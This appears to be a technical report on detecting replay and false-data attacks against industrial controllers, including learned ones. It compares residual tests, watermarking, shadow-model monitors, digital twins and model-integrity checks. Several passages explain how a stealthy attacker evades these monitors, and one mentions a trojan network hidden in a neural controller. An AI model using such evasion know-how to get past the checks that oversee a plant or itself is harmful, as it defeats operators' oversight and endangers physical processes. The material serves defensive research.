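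Recording a controller's values, the first stage of a replay attack, is easy. Help Net Security reports that between September and November 2025 the network company Cato counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial controllers over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. All the attempts to write values came from one machine. Most of the reads were probably scans for exposed equipment, but anyone who can read a controller's values repeatedly can also record them.

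The food plant incident is the more typical threat to a learned controller. The plant's sensors may have been working perfectly while the valves no longer followed commands. The residual tests described earlier suit this case well, because accurate readings soon differ from those the commands should have produced.

### How far an undetected attacker can push the process

If a monitor cannot catch every attack, it can still limit the damage. In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring this limit directly. They assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays undetected. They then plot two quantities for each detector:

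- the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time
- the average time between false alarms

The better detector is the one that allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

The choice of test matters a lot for the tank. With the Kalman filter described earlier, a simple limit of 2.4 mm on the residual raises one false alarm every 20 hours. If every residual were just under that limit, the filter's estimate would drift from the true level by 0.43 mm a second, or about 1,550 mm an hour.

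A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate as the simple limit (k = 0.5 and h = 10) raises an alarm if the residual averages more than half a standard deviation, or 0.28 mm, for long. An attacker who avoids the alarm can therefore add only about 180 mm of error an hour. If the tank overflows 300 mm above its normal maximum, the attacker needs about 12 minutes to hide an overflow from the simple limit and about 100 minutes to hide it from the CUSUM.

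An engineer can halve the limit to 90 mm an hour by halving k to 0.25, but h then has to rise to about 18 to keep the same false alarm rate. The test would then take about 25 seconds instead of 20 to detect an ordinary shift of one standard deviation.

Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern in a water-treatment testbed. The water overflowed at 1.1 metres, and the PLC closed the inlet when the reading reached 0.8 metres, so an attacker had to hide a further 0.3 metres of rise to cause an overflow. They ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With a simple limit, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. A CUSUM with a false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any spill. That false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only eight hours of normal operation, or about three alarms.

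How quickly an undetected attack can do damage depends on the model as well as the test. In another stage of the testbed, a pump adds acid to the water, and a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes. A simple linear model with a CUSUM caught every attack the team first tried. The team then designed attacks to stay undetected, and these brought the pH below 5 in less than three minutes against a more detailed linear model and in more than five minutes against the best nonlinear model. However, the comparison covered only settings with a false alarm about every two minutes, which is more than any operator would accept.

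The choice of controller gives less protection. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues found that a controller with an integral term, which reacts to accumulated error, eventually cancelled the effect of a stealthy attack on the equipment. The controller did not reduce the lasting effect of an attack on the sensors, because its corrections were based on a false reading.

All these limits hold only if the attack has to disturb the residual. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the monitor expects while driving the plant anywhere. The residual then contains only noise, and no threshold limits the damage.

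### Adding a random signal to the commands

Watermarking keeps old readings from matching the plant's present state. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and the monitor checks that the readings reflect that signal. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli.

Suppose that a pump draws one litre a second from the tank and the controller holds the level steady by adjusting the inlet. The floor area is one square metre, so an extra litre a second raises the level by 1 mm a second. Watermarking then works as follows:

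1. Each second, the controller calculates its usual adjustment and adds a random amount ξ(k), with an average of zero and a variance of V. Only the controller and the monitor know ξ(k).
2. The monitor's Kalman filter receives the full command, including ξ(k), and predicts the level from it.
3. If the sensor is live, the reading moves as the filter predicted. The watermark cancels out of the residual, whose variance stays at S = 0.305 mm².
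4. Under replay, the readings contain the effects of an old random signal, ξ′(k), but the filter predicts the effects of the new one. The gap d(k) no longer dies away, because each second adds a new difference:

d(k+1) = 0.74 × d(k) + ξ(k) − ξ′(k)

The old and new signals are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the residual rises to

S + 2V / (1 − 0.74²) = S + 4.4V

The usual test for replay is the chi-square statistic that monitors already use for residuals, which is g = r²/S for a single sensor. Its average is 1 in normal operation and 1 + 4.4V/S under replay. If V is small, a single value does little to distinguish the two, so the monitor has to average many values.

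A more sensitive test uses the fact that the monitor knows the random signal. Let m(k) be the total effect that recent random signals should have on the filter's prediction, so that m(k+1) = 0.74 × m(k) + ξ(k). The monitor then calculates

T = average of r(k) × m(k)

With a live sensor, T stays close to zero. Under replay, the prediction rises and falls with m(k) but the reading does not follow, so T settles at −2.2V.

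The cost is that the watermark disturbs the process. Khazraei and colleagues measure control cost as the long-run average of

W × (level error)² + U × (adjustment)²

where the weights W and U set how much the operator cares about an accurate level and about the effort of controlling it. If only the level matters, with W = 1 and U = 0, the cost is the variance of the level, and the watermark adds 5.3V to it. The table gives the results for three sizes of watermark. The last two columns show how long each test needs to detect replay nine times out of ten, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test.

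| Standard deviation of watermark (litres a second) | Standard deviation of level | Residual variance under replay | Time using average g | Time using T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 mm | 0.305 mm² | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| 0.05 | 0.33 mm | 0.316 mm² | 6 hours | 13 minutes |
| 0.10 | 0.39 mm | 0.349 mm² | 23 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.20 | 0.56 mm | 0.480 mm² | 2 minutes | 80 seconds |

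For small watermarks, T's detection time is roughly proportional to 1/V, while the added disturbance is proportional to V, so halving the detection time roughly doubles the disturbance. In this tank the disturbance is trivial, since even the largest watermark moves the level by about half a millimetre. It could matter much more in a process that has to hold a temperature or a chemical dose very accurately.

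Watermarking also helps detect a gauge that freezes while the tank is steady, which passive tests can miss. The watermark changes the water level slightly, and a frozen gauge will not show the change. A failed test does not prove the sensor is at fault, though, because a jammed inlet valve also keeps the reading from responding.

Khazraei and colleagues avoid constant disturbance from an independent noise source by generating their detector's signal from the difference between the measured and estimated outputs. The engineer chooses the detector's settings so that the signal stays stable in normal operation but grows without limit under replay. The chance of an alarm therefore rises over time during a replay, whereas with ordinary watermarking it stays the same from one reading to the next. They report faster detection than watermarking for the same number of alarms, but only in simulation.

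All of these methods depend on keeping some information from the attacker. According to Khojasteh and colleagues, an attacker who knows the plant's dynamics and can also see the control commands cannot be detected, because the false readings can include the right response to the watermark. An attacker can also defeat watermarking by replaying the old commands to the monitor along with the old readings. Zhao and colleagues show that the monitor's residuals are then normal, because the readings and commands are consistent with each other. An engineer can prevent this by putting the monitor and controller on the same computer, so that the monitor gets the commands directly from the controller.

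Some equipment cannot carry this kind of watermark. The valves and pumps in the tank experiment by Urbina and colleagues were either on or off, so a controller could not add a small random amount to their flow. It could vary when they switched, but frequent switching wears pumps out.

### Looking for the join

Parity-space detection needs no watermark and can work even if the attacker replays both readings and commands. It checks for the moment the attacker switches from live data to the recording.

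The monitor takes a window of s + 1 readings and the commands for the same period. It multiplies them by a matrix that cancels the unknown starting state of the process, much as y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ cancelled the tank's starting level and filling rate. The result, called the residual, should be noise of known size. But if a window contains both live and recorded readings, no single starting state accounts for both parts. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a steady process the average of the residual then stays at zero, but its covariance changes.

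The change is brief because after s more readings the whole window consists of recorded data, which is consistent with itself. The change appears again when the attack ends and live data returns. Zhao and colleagues simulated a system with three state variables and set s to 9. They replayed 50 steps of readings and commands from 300 steps earlier. The chi-square statistic changed for 9 steps at each end of the attack, and a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the two hypotheses fit the data, changed for 18. They also simulated four ordinary faults, which produced different patterns, so the method may help an operator tell a fault from a replay.

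Good control makes the join between recorded and live readings harder to find. In the tank without a watermark, the level normally stays within about 0.3 mm of its target, so the recorded and live levels are almost the same. At the join, the variance of the change from one reading to the next is only about a third higher than usual. The chance that this change exceeds a three-sigma limit rises from 0.27% to about 1%, so the monitor would almost always miss it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in a one-variable system from earlier watermarking research, where even an optimised parity test performed poorly.

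Their remedy is to have the sensor send a running total in place of each reading:

total(k) = total(k − 1) + y(k)

The receiver subtracts the previous total from the new one to recover the reading for the controller. Because random errors add up, totals from different times usually differ a lot. In the tank, with readings expressed as deviations from the target, sensor noise alone would typically separate two totals recorded five minutes apart by almost 9 mm. An attacker who switches to old totals creates a jump of about that size. Sending totals greatly improved detection in the simulation.

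The sensor must be able to calculate and send the running total, and a false reading introduced before that calculation leaves no break in the total to detect. The monitor has only a few seconds to detect the start or end of an attack. If it misses the start, or is installed after the attack has begun, it gets no further evidence until the attack stops. All the tests were simulations, so the method's false alarm rate is still unknown for a working plant, where operators change targets and equipment starts and stops.

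### Varying the setpoint

Watermarking and parity-space tests both need a good model of the process. Dai, He and colleagues avoid this need in *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification* by adding random noise to the setpoint, the target value the controller tries to maintain. A healthy reading should follow these small changes. A detector trained on normal data can learn this relation without equations for the plant.

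For a linear system under standard PID control, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, Dai and colleagues show that changing the setpoint has the same effect as adding a watermark to the command. Let Δs(k) be the noise added to the setpoint, b the effect of the command on the process and β a factor that depends on the controller's settings. The monitor calculates e(k), the part of the next reading that the previous reading and the command for an unchanged setpoint do not explain. It then runs two tests:

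average of e² = b²β² × (variance of Δs) + process noise variance

average of (e − bβΔs)² = process noise variance

If the readings are genuine, subtracting the known effect of the setpoint noise removes the variance that the noise added. Replayed readings contain the effects of old noise, so subtracting the effect of the new noise adds variance, and the readings fail the second test.

The paper concludes that this gives perfect detection in a linear system. But the proof uses averages over unlimited time, which a finite stretch of false readings does not change. The proof therefore does not show how quickly the tests would catch an attack, or that they would catch a short one.

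Dai and colleagues also tested the idea on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a nonlinear chemical plant with 41 measured variables. Once an hour, they changed the setpoint for the reactor's liquid level by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the same as the normal variation in the reading. They simulated nine attacks on the level sensor: three that blocked the readings so that the controller used a past average, three that replayed readings from 4 to 17 hours earlier, and three that injected random values with realistic statistics.

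The table shows the results for TranAD, a neural anomaly detector. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a higher anomaly score to a random moment under attack than to a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | AUC, constant setpoint | AUC, changing setpoint | Average delay, constant setpoint | Average delay, changing setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked readings | 92.5% | 93.1% | 3.6 hours | 3.7 hours |
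| Replay | 87.1% | 98.5% | 5.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Injected values | 95.2% | 99.6% | 2.6 hours | 0.6 hours |

The improvement was greatest for replay, as one would expect. But a detector must be able to learn the relation. Isolation forest, a simpler method that looks for easily separated data points, improved only from 56.2% to 58.7% on replay.

The results were weaker when the attacker could choose any of seven sensors and the team varied all seven setpoints at once, with less noise on each. Across 15 attacks, TranAD's average AUC rose from 62.9% to 68.9%. Its AUC improved in 11 cases and got worse in four, one of them a replay. Changes to one setpoint disturb other parts of a connected plant, which may hide some attacks and expose others.

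Average output did not change, and running costs rose only from $113.92 to $113.94 an hour. The paper reports this as a 2.42% increase, but its figures give about 0.02%.

Slow detection is a more serious limitation. The setpoint changed only once an hour because the process responds slowly, and the average replay went undetected for well over an hour. A learned controller could act on thousands of false readings in that time. The method also assumes the attacker cannot see the setpoint, which many plants display on operators' screens and log in the historian.

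### Tying a reading to its sensor

Hardware authentication is instead meant to prove which device produced a reading. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns an input, called a challenge, into a response that depends on tiny manufacturing differences. Another copy of the same circuit gives a different response, so the response can identify the chip without a stored key. Unlike a noise fingerprint, a PUF can receive a new challenge each time, so an attacker cannot pass the check by replaying an old recording.

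*A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (Oun, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the level sensor of a simulated water tank connected to a working PLC. The PUF compares the distortion in 18 small circuits with stored averages and produces an 18-bit response. During an initial enrolment period, the system stores pairs of tank levels and PUF responses. Later, whenever the level is within 2 units of a multiple of 20 (about a fifth of the range), it checks whether the new pair is among those stored. At other levels, it keeps its last result. A separate check raises an alarm if recent readings span a wider range than they did during enrolment.

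In 5.18 hours of normal operation, the system classified 99.97% of 286,281 samples correctly. The 72 errors occurred in five of the eleven half-hour periods, with 13 to 16 in each. At about 15 samples a second, these could be five false alarms of about one second each, or roughly one an hour, which an operator might find a nuisance despite the high accuracy.

The system also caught all 12 injected events, which were three spikes, six hard-over faults and three cases in which a hidden circuit in the sensor subtracted a constant from the reading. But the range check raised the alarm every time, not the PUF. A simple limit on how much the level can change in a short time would probably have caught them too. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the hardware match can detect a false reading.

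Oun and colleagues did not test replay attacks. Their PUF was emulated in software from recorded circuit data, and it read the sensor's value from the PLC's memory. An attacker who replaced the value before it reached the PLC might well pass the check by replaying a recorded level that the system had already enrolled.

A stronger design would put the PUF inside the sensor and have it authenticate each measurement in response to a new challenge from the monitor. That would stop an attacker on the network from substituting old readings. But neither this design nor a cryptographic signature would help if a magnetic field had already distorted the voltage inside the sensor.

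## What agreement between a shadow model and the deployed model shows

A monitor can also compare the output of the deployed model, which drives the plant, with the output of a shadow model and raise an alarm if they differ too much. This suits learned controllers because it needs no equations for the plant, but two models that receive the same false reading may make the same mistake. The meaning of agreement therefore depends on how the models differ and where each one gets its input.

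### Three arrangements

Let f₁ be the deployed model with input y₁, and f₂ the shadow model with input y₂. The monitor calculates

d = f₁(y₁) − f₂(y₂)

This difference can become abnormal because of the models or because of their inputs. The table shows three ways to set up the comparison.

| Arrangement | What disagreement can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A different model on the same input | An unusual input, or a change to the deployed model | A false reading within the usual range |
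| An identical copy with input from a trusted path | A value substituted on the ordinary path | A value that was already false before the paths split |
| A different model on different sensors | A false reading from one sensor | Matching errors in both sets of sensors |

Two networks trained separately on the same data usually give similar outputs within the range of that data. Outside that range, training did not constrain their outputs, so they may diverge. If the tank's training data covers levels from 400 to 800 mm, a spoofed reading of 1,500 mm may well make the models disagree. A gauge frozen at 600 mm probably will not, because both models were trained on levels in that range. Comparing the models works better for detecting tampering with the deployed model's weights, since the shadow model still responds as before.

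An identical copy of the deployed model gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between processors. An engineer might run a second wire from the level sensor to the copy, bypassing the historian. Any larger difference in output then means that the two paths delivered different values or that one of the models has changed. Comparing the inputs directly would be more sensitive, because a model can give the same output for different inputs, but comparing outputs shows whether the false value would change what the plant does. Neither comparison reveals a frozen sensor, because both wires carry the same frozen value.

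A shadow model that uses different sensors could compute the valve command from the outlet pressure, without the level gauge. If the gauge freezes, only the deployed model's output stops following the water level. However, the two models normally agree less closely than models that share sensors, because each responds to the noise of its own sensors.

### How far a false reading moves the difference

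A model's sensitivity to a sensor, s, is how much its output changes when the reading changes by one unit. For small changes, one can treat it as constant. A false offset b then moves the deployed model's output by s₁b and the shadow model's by s₂b, so the difference moves by

(s₁ − s₂) × b

This shift has to stand out from the normal spread of d. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' errors in normal operation, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the spread is

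√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the tank's gauge reads 5 mm too high. Each model outputs the percentage by which to close the inlet valve, with a normal error of 1 percentage point. The deployed model closes the valve by 1.0 point for every extra millimetre.

In the first case, the shadow model uses the same gauge and closes the valve by 0.9 points per millimetre. The same ripples disturb both outputs, so ρ is high, say 0.8. The false offset shifts the difference between the outputs by (1.0 − 0.9) × 5 = 0.5 points, and the normal spread of that difference is √(2 − 1.6) = 0.63 points. With a three-sigma limit of 1.90 points, about 1.4% of samples raise an alarm, assuming bell-curve errors. Both commands are badly wrong, by 5 and 4.5 points, but the monitor checks only the difference between them.

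If the shadow model instead ignores the gauge, so that s₂ is 0 and ρ is only 0.2, the difference moves by the full 5 points. The spread rises to √(2 − 0.4) = 1.26 points, but 83% of samples now exceed the three-sigma limit.

| What goes wrong | Shadow model's input | Shift in the difference | Normal spread | Samples that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge reads 5 mm high | Same gauge | 0.5 points | 0.63 points | 1.4% |
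| Gauge reads 5 mm high | Other sensors | 5 points | 1.26 points | 83% |
| Someone alters the deployed model by 5 points | Same gauge | 5 points | 0.63 points | Almost 100% |

In the last row, with the shared gauge, the monitor catches almost every sample from an altered model but almost none with a false offset. Detecting altered models is therefore no evidence that a comparison can also detect false sensor readings.

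The shadow model that tracks the deployed model most closely will give few false alarms, but the two may match closely because they depend on the same sensor. In this example, when both models use the same gauge, an offset must reach 19 mm before the comparison detects it in half of all samples, compared with 3.8 mm when the shadow model uses other sensors. If the gauge froze while the tank was filling at 0.1 mm a second, the error would reach 3.8 mm after about 38 seconds and 19 mm after about 190 seconds.

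### What follows when the models agree

People often treat agreement as evidence that the readings are good. Written out, the argument is:

- **Premise 1:** the difference between the two outputs is within its limit.
- **Premise 2:** a reading false enough to matter would push the difference past the limit.
- **Premise 3:** no second error is cancelling the first.
- **Conclusion:** no reading is false enough to matter.

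The monitor checks only the first premise. The second depends on the sensitivities, and it fails when both models use the false reading in much the same way. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is 5 mm too high. If the models share the gauge, their agreement lowers the chance that the reading is false only to about one in 1,010, compared with about one in 5,900 if the shadow model uses other sensors.

The third premise fails if an attacker falsifies both sets of sensors so that the outputs move together. It can also fail by accident, for instance if two gauges share a faulty power supply.

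Adding models does not help against a perfect copy of normal readings, for the same reason that passive tests fail against replay. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of mobile radio networks, constructs two different system histories that produce identical measurements. The paper notes that a measured error rate cannot describe this failure, because it treats the monitor's errors as random draws.

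The practical solution is to add evidence that neither model has used. *BALLAST* (2026) does this for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error. The agent keeps changing the configuration of an industrial control network to make it harder to attack, and a digital twin forecasts the effect of each change before the agent may carry it out. Because the twin could be wrong, BALLAST adds two checks. One raises an alarm if the twin and the sensors agree but the water entering and leaving does not account for the change in level. The other raises an alarm if the twin and the sensors suddenly diverge while the water entering and leaving still accounts for the change in level. In the tank, the first check would raise an alarm if the twin and the gauge both stayed at 600 mm while the flow meters showed water coming in and none going out.

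### What follows when they disagree

The opposite inference runs from disagreement to tampering:

- **Premise 1:** the difference has passed its limit.
- **Premise 2:** this rarely happens in normal operation.
- **Premise 3:** nothing except tampering is likely to have caused it now.
- **Conclusion:** someone has tampered with a reading or a model.

Even random noise weakens this argument. If one reading in 1,000 is false by 5 mm, the comparison with separate sensors raises more than three alarms from noise for every one from a false reading. With the shared gauge, only about one alarm in 200 comes from a false reading. Drift, training and delay could also explain an alarm, and unlike noise, their effects can last.

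The shadow model's sensors may drift instead of the deployed model's. If the pressure sensor drifts, the outputs diverge just as they would if the level gauge were wrong, so the difference alone does not show which sensor to replace. Wear in the plant can also make the outputs diverge, because it can change the relation between level and pressure that the models learned.

Models also disagree because of how they were trained. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a neural network trained to copy a conventional controller that steers a simulated robot along a path. With no attack, the robot's total position error over the run was 57.84 with the copy, about 5.5% more than the 54.82 with the original. The paper describes this as close enough for control, but a monitor with a tight limit might flag the difference. The paper also describes a hidden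 network that multiplies the wheel commands by a factor. Comparing outputs cannot reveal this network while the factor is 1, because the commands do not change.

Small differences between the models can grow if they have memory. Suppose both models add up past level errors, and each millimetre of error changes the valve command by 0.01 points a second. If retraining has given the shadow model a target 1 mm higher, it has a constant 1 mm error that it cannot correct. After an hour, its command is 36 points away from the deployed model's. Engineers can prevent this by regularly copying the deployed model's memory into the shadow model, although this also copies any effect of a false reading.

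Delay matters most when the plant is changing quickly. If the valve command is moving by 10 points a second and the shadow model's input arrives 0.2 seconds late, the outputs differ by 2 points, which exceeds the limit of 1.90 points in the example with the shared gauge.

When both models accept the same kind of input, an engineer can narrow down the cause by saving both inputs at the moment of the alarm and running each model on each input. If the models agree whenever they receive the same input, the paths delivered different data. If they disagree on the same input, the models differ, and the next step is to check their versions and weights. To test for delay, the engineer can shift one record by a fraction of a second and repeat the comparison. These checks don't show whether somebody acted deliberately, because a misconfigured network and an attacker can both deliver an old value.

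### Choosing what to compare

Comparing actions is useful because actions are what affect the plant. *MDRC* (2026), a study of learned traffic-signal control with corrupted sensors, describes an attacker who has a fixed budget for altering the readings and chooses the false input that most changes the controller's action probabilities. A defender with an identical copy of the controller on a trusted path could measure the same change.

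A false reading can greatly change a controller's probabilities without changing the action it chooses. Suppose a controller picks whichever of two traffic-light phases has the higher probability. A false reading that moves the probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40 leaves the choice unchanged, while a move from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55 reverses it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of distance between probabilities, is 0.23 for the first change and 0.02 for the second. A monitor that compares choices catches only the second change, which may do more immediate harm, but comparing probabilities gives an earlier warning by detecting the first.

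Actions also stop reflecting changes in the reading when they reach their limits. Once the tank's valve is fully closed, a higher reading changes neither model's command, so both sensitivities are zero. The error becomes visible only when the level falls enough for the valve to reopen.

Comparing state estimates, such as each model's estimate of the water level, avoids this problem. The estimates keep changing even when the valve cannot, and a difference in millimetres is easier to trace to a gauge than a difference in valve commands. But many learned controllers map readings directly to actions without producing such an estimate. An engineer then has to train a separate estimator, and its agreement with the shadow model does not show that the controller itself is working.

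Confidence is the least useful of the three for detecting false sensor readings, because two models can both give high confidence scores when a gauge is frozen at an ordinary level. Comparing confidence may help with unusual inputs, but the engineer first has to calibrate both scores against real outcomes, since 0.9 from one network may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

As with residuals, a CUSUM detects small differences sooner than a simple limit does. In the example with the shared gauge, the offset moves the difference by 0.79 standard deviations. If each sample's error is independent of the last, the three-sigma limit raises an alarm after 73 samples on average, while a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 10 raises one after about 33.

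Adding up the differences between the models' outputs won't reveal a false sensor if both models are equally sensitive to it, because the shift is zero. It can also raise a false alarm, since a steady 0.5-point difference caused by training triggers the CUSUM as quickly as the false gauge does. Engineers can measure the average difference in normal operation and subtract it, but if the gauge was already wrong at the time, they will also subtract the difference it caused.

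### Rerunning a water plant's controllers

In 2020, Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, presented SCADMAN, a monitor that reruns the control code of an entire plant. It merges the programs of all the PLCs into one and runs the result beside a model of the physical process. In each cycle, it does four things:

1. It predicts the sensor readings from the last accepted readings and commands.
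2. It compares the reported readings with the predictions.
3. It runs the merged control code on the accepted readings to find which commands the PLCs should have given.
4. It compares these with the reported commands, then uses the accepted values to start the next cycle.

SCADMAN's comparison of commands is similar to using an identical copy as the shadow model. Because the control code is the same, differences in training cannot explain a disagreement. But SCADMAN has no separate wire to each sensor and relies instead on the PLCs' own reports and the physical links between them. For example, if an attacker takes over one PLC and secretly opens a valve, another PLC should measure the extra flow.

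Near a switching point, a small error in the estimate could make the copy give the wrong command. SCADMAN therefore runs the code for a range of possible readings. In one example, the code switches equipment at 800 and the estimate lies between 799.3 and 800.5, so the monitor accepts both "on" and "off".

Adepu and colleagues tested SCADMAN on recorded data from SWaT. It detected all 36 attacks, as well as replay attacks from an earlier study. Without the range of readings, its false positive rate was 0.36%, or about 310 seconds a day if the rate counts one-second samples. With the range and a 5 mm limit on tank levels, it had no false positives in the seven days of normal data.

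These results depend on an authenticated connection to the monitor and on the attacker controlling only some of the PLCs. SCADMAN also cannot identify which PLC is at fault. Adepu and colleagues did not measure the detection delay, because they expect operators to take much longer than that to react, but a learned controller does not take that long.

Slow attacks are harder to detect because each accepted reading becomes the basis for the next prediction. A false level could in principle move by almost 5 mm per sample, or 300 mm in a minute, without failing the level check. Adepu and colleagues argue that the PLCs' safety rules would stop the plant from reaching a dangerous state, and that SCADMAN would detect a PLC that broke those rules. This works if the readings are true and the PLC is compromised, but if the level reading itself is false, the safety rule and SCADMAN's copy of it may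 both use the false value. They also suggest predicting over several cycles at once, which would reveal slow changes but make each prediction less precise.

### Two networks watching one motor

Sinha, Taylor and colleagues ran a small experiment in 2021 (*Industrial Control System Anomaly Detection Using Convolutional Neural Network Consensus*) in which two neural networks classified the state of an industrial motor from different data. One read the command packets sent by the motor's controller, and the other read the signal from a gyroscope that picked up the motor's vibration. Each network classified the motor as fast, medium, slow, reversing, halted or off. An attacker who changes the motor's behaviour has to falsify both streams consistently to keep the networks in agreement.

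The two streams were hard to line up because gyroscope readings arrived at a steady rate, packets came irregularly, and the motor took time to respond. The team gave each network 100 samples at a time so that small timing errors mattered less. The gyroscope network also tended to confuse "halted" with "off", two states in which the motor is not turning.

For these reasons the networks disagreed in about 15% of predictions even in normal operation. Sinha and colleagues counted disagreements over windows of 20 predictions and set the alarm at 18%, so a window averages three disagreements in normal operation and four trigger the alarm. If disagreements were independent, about 35% of healthy windows would contain at least four, so a threshold this close to normal needs careful testing on a new machine.

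The paper tests the detector on 18 normal runs and 24 runs in which a device between the controller and the motor changed commands or falsified replies. Recall, the share of anomalies caught, was 0.87, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.88. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.89, but these values would give about 0.875. It does not report how many false alarms occurred per hour.

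The typical delay was 395 milliseconds, measured from the first disagreement rather than the start of the attack. The calculation uses ten readings per millisecond, but the team had discarded every second reading, so the real delay may have been closer to 800 milliseconds. The experiment supports the idea that separate data can expose an inconsistency, but both networks were classifiers and neither controlled the motor.

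### Digital twins in 2026

A digital twin can shadow the plant instead of the controller. In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) trained a neural network on normal data to predict sensor readings up to ten steps ahead. Their detector summarises the prediction errors, scores how unusual they are and adds up the scores with a CUSUM. They also tested the detector with the twin's input delayed by ten steps, as a slow network might cause.

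| Dataset | Attacks found, normal twin | False alarm rate | Attacks found, delayed twin | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 35 of 35 | 1.65% |
| HAI | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 49 of 50 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 4 of 5 | 1.67% |

The delayed twin seems to do better, and the false alarm rates suggest this is simply because it raised alarms so often. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest instead that delay can make attacks more visible. They define the false alarm rate as how often the detector enters an alarm state in normal operation. The detector holds each alarm for 10 steps and then blocks new ones for another 50, so it can start at most about one alarm every 60 steps, or 1.67%. If the rate counts new alarms per step, the delayed twin was raising false alarms almost as often as its settings allowed.

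An attack counts as detected if at least one alarm occurs while it lasts. On SWaT, even the normal twin's false alarm rate of 1.38% would mean a false alarm about every 72 seconds, so an attack lasting several minutes would very likely overlap with one by chance. The perfect score on SWaT is therefore weak evidence. The method is also not designed to distinguish harmless delay from an attack, and the study does not cover attackers who compromise both the twin and the plant.

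Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026) added physical constraints to the twin in *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins*. The training loss penalizes the network if its predicted flows and tank levels do not balance, or if its predicted pressure drop does not match the flow through a pipe. A second network then classifies the residuals as normal, as an attack on one part of the plant, or as an attack on several parts.

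On SWaT, the system had an F1 score of 0.894 for attacks, a false alarm rate of 3.3% and an average detection time of 43.7 seconds. On WADI, the figures were 0.866, 4.2% and 51.4 seconds. Removing the balance constraint on SWaT roughly doubled the false alarm rate, to 6.7%, which suggests that physical knowledge adds information missing from the data. The comparison with other detectors is less informative. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge that it favours their method, which they trained to separate the types of attack, whereas they trained the others only to recognise normal data.

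A false alarm rate of 3.3% would mean about 48 minutes of false alarms a day. Requiring more confidence before an alarm cut the rate to 1.1%, or 16 minutes a day, but lengthened the average detection time to 56.2 seconds. The rate reached 8.7% in the worst hour because operators were changing setpoints at the end of a shift. It rose to 18.3% when the team moved the system from SWaT to WADI without retuning, and retuning on a tenth of WADI's normal data lowered it to 8.9%. These are examples of harmless disagreement caused by training on conditions that no longer apply.

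Both twins predict readings from earlier readings of the same plant, so a false value soon affects the prediction as well as the measurement. Homaei and colleagues accept that an attacker could evade their twin by falsifying several sensors' readings in a way that satisfies the conservation equations, but they consider this very unlikely because the attacker would need access to every PLC at once.

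### Checking a deployed network by its power use

A monitor can also compare a deployed model with a record of the model's past behaviour. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) does this by measuring the power a small processor draws while running a neural network. Changing the network's weights changes the numbers in its calculations, which slightly changes how much power the processor draws.

Before deployment, Paul and Zuzak ran each unaltered network 500 times on the same test input. They filtered most of the noise from the power traces, kept one trace as a template and measured how closely the other 499 matched it. Later, they ran the deployed network five times on that input and used the Mann-Whitney test to compare the new match scores with the old ones. The test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower.

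Michscan was tested on four networks for recognising speech or images, with three kinds of tampering: retraining with a hidden trigger, retraining on false labels, and flipping stored bits. With five traces, it correctly classified all 1,200 altered cases and all 400 unaltered ones. With three traces, it caught only 568 of the altered cases and wrongly flagged 205 of the unaltered ones.

The false alarms with three traces cast some doubt on the test's perfect result. Paul and Zuzak set the threshold at a probability of 10⁻⁵, so a valid test should flag an unaltered network about once in 100,000 checks, however few traces it uses. With three traces, the test flagged unaltered networks in about half of the checks, which suggests that the traces did not meet its assumptions. The stated probability is therefore not a reliable false alarm rate, and 400 correct results on one type of processor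 cannot establish a rate that low.

Michscan can help detect an altered model but not a false sensor reading, because the check replaces the sensor reading with a fixed test input. A frozen gauge could send the unaltered network the wrong level all day without affecting the result. Paul and Zuzak note that a hardware fault or a change in the surroundings can alter the power use, so a failed check does not prove that someone changed the model. The template applies only to one device and one version of the network, so an engineer has to record a new one after every update.

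### Little direct evidence on learned controllers

None of these experiments ran a shadow model beside a learned controller and then falsified one of the controller's sensors. SCADMAN copied ordinary PLC programs, whose rules an engineer can read. The motor experiment compared classifiers, the twins predicted readings, and Michscan checked networks that recognise speech and images. MDRC involves a learned controller, but it uses the change in action to design an attack. These studies support parts of the method, but they do not show how often the whole method would catch a false reading.

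Learned controllers may also be harder to protect than the systems in these tests. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers controllers that learn which actions work without building an explicit model of the plant. The paper describes detection as particularly challenging when an attacker feeds these controllers signals that look statistically normal. Such a controller does not predict the next reading, so a monitor needs another source for the expected value.

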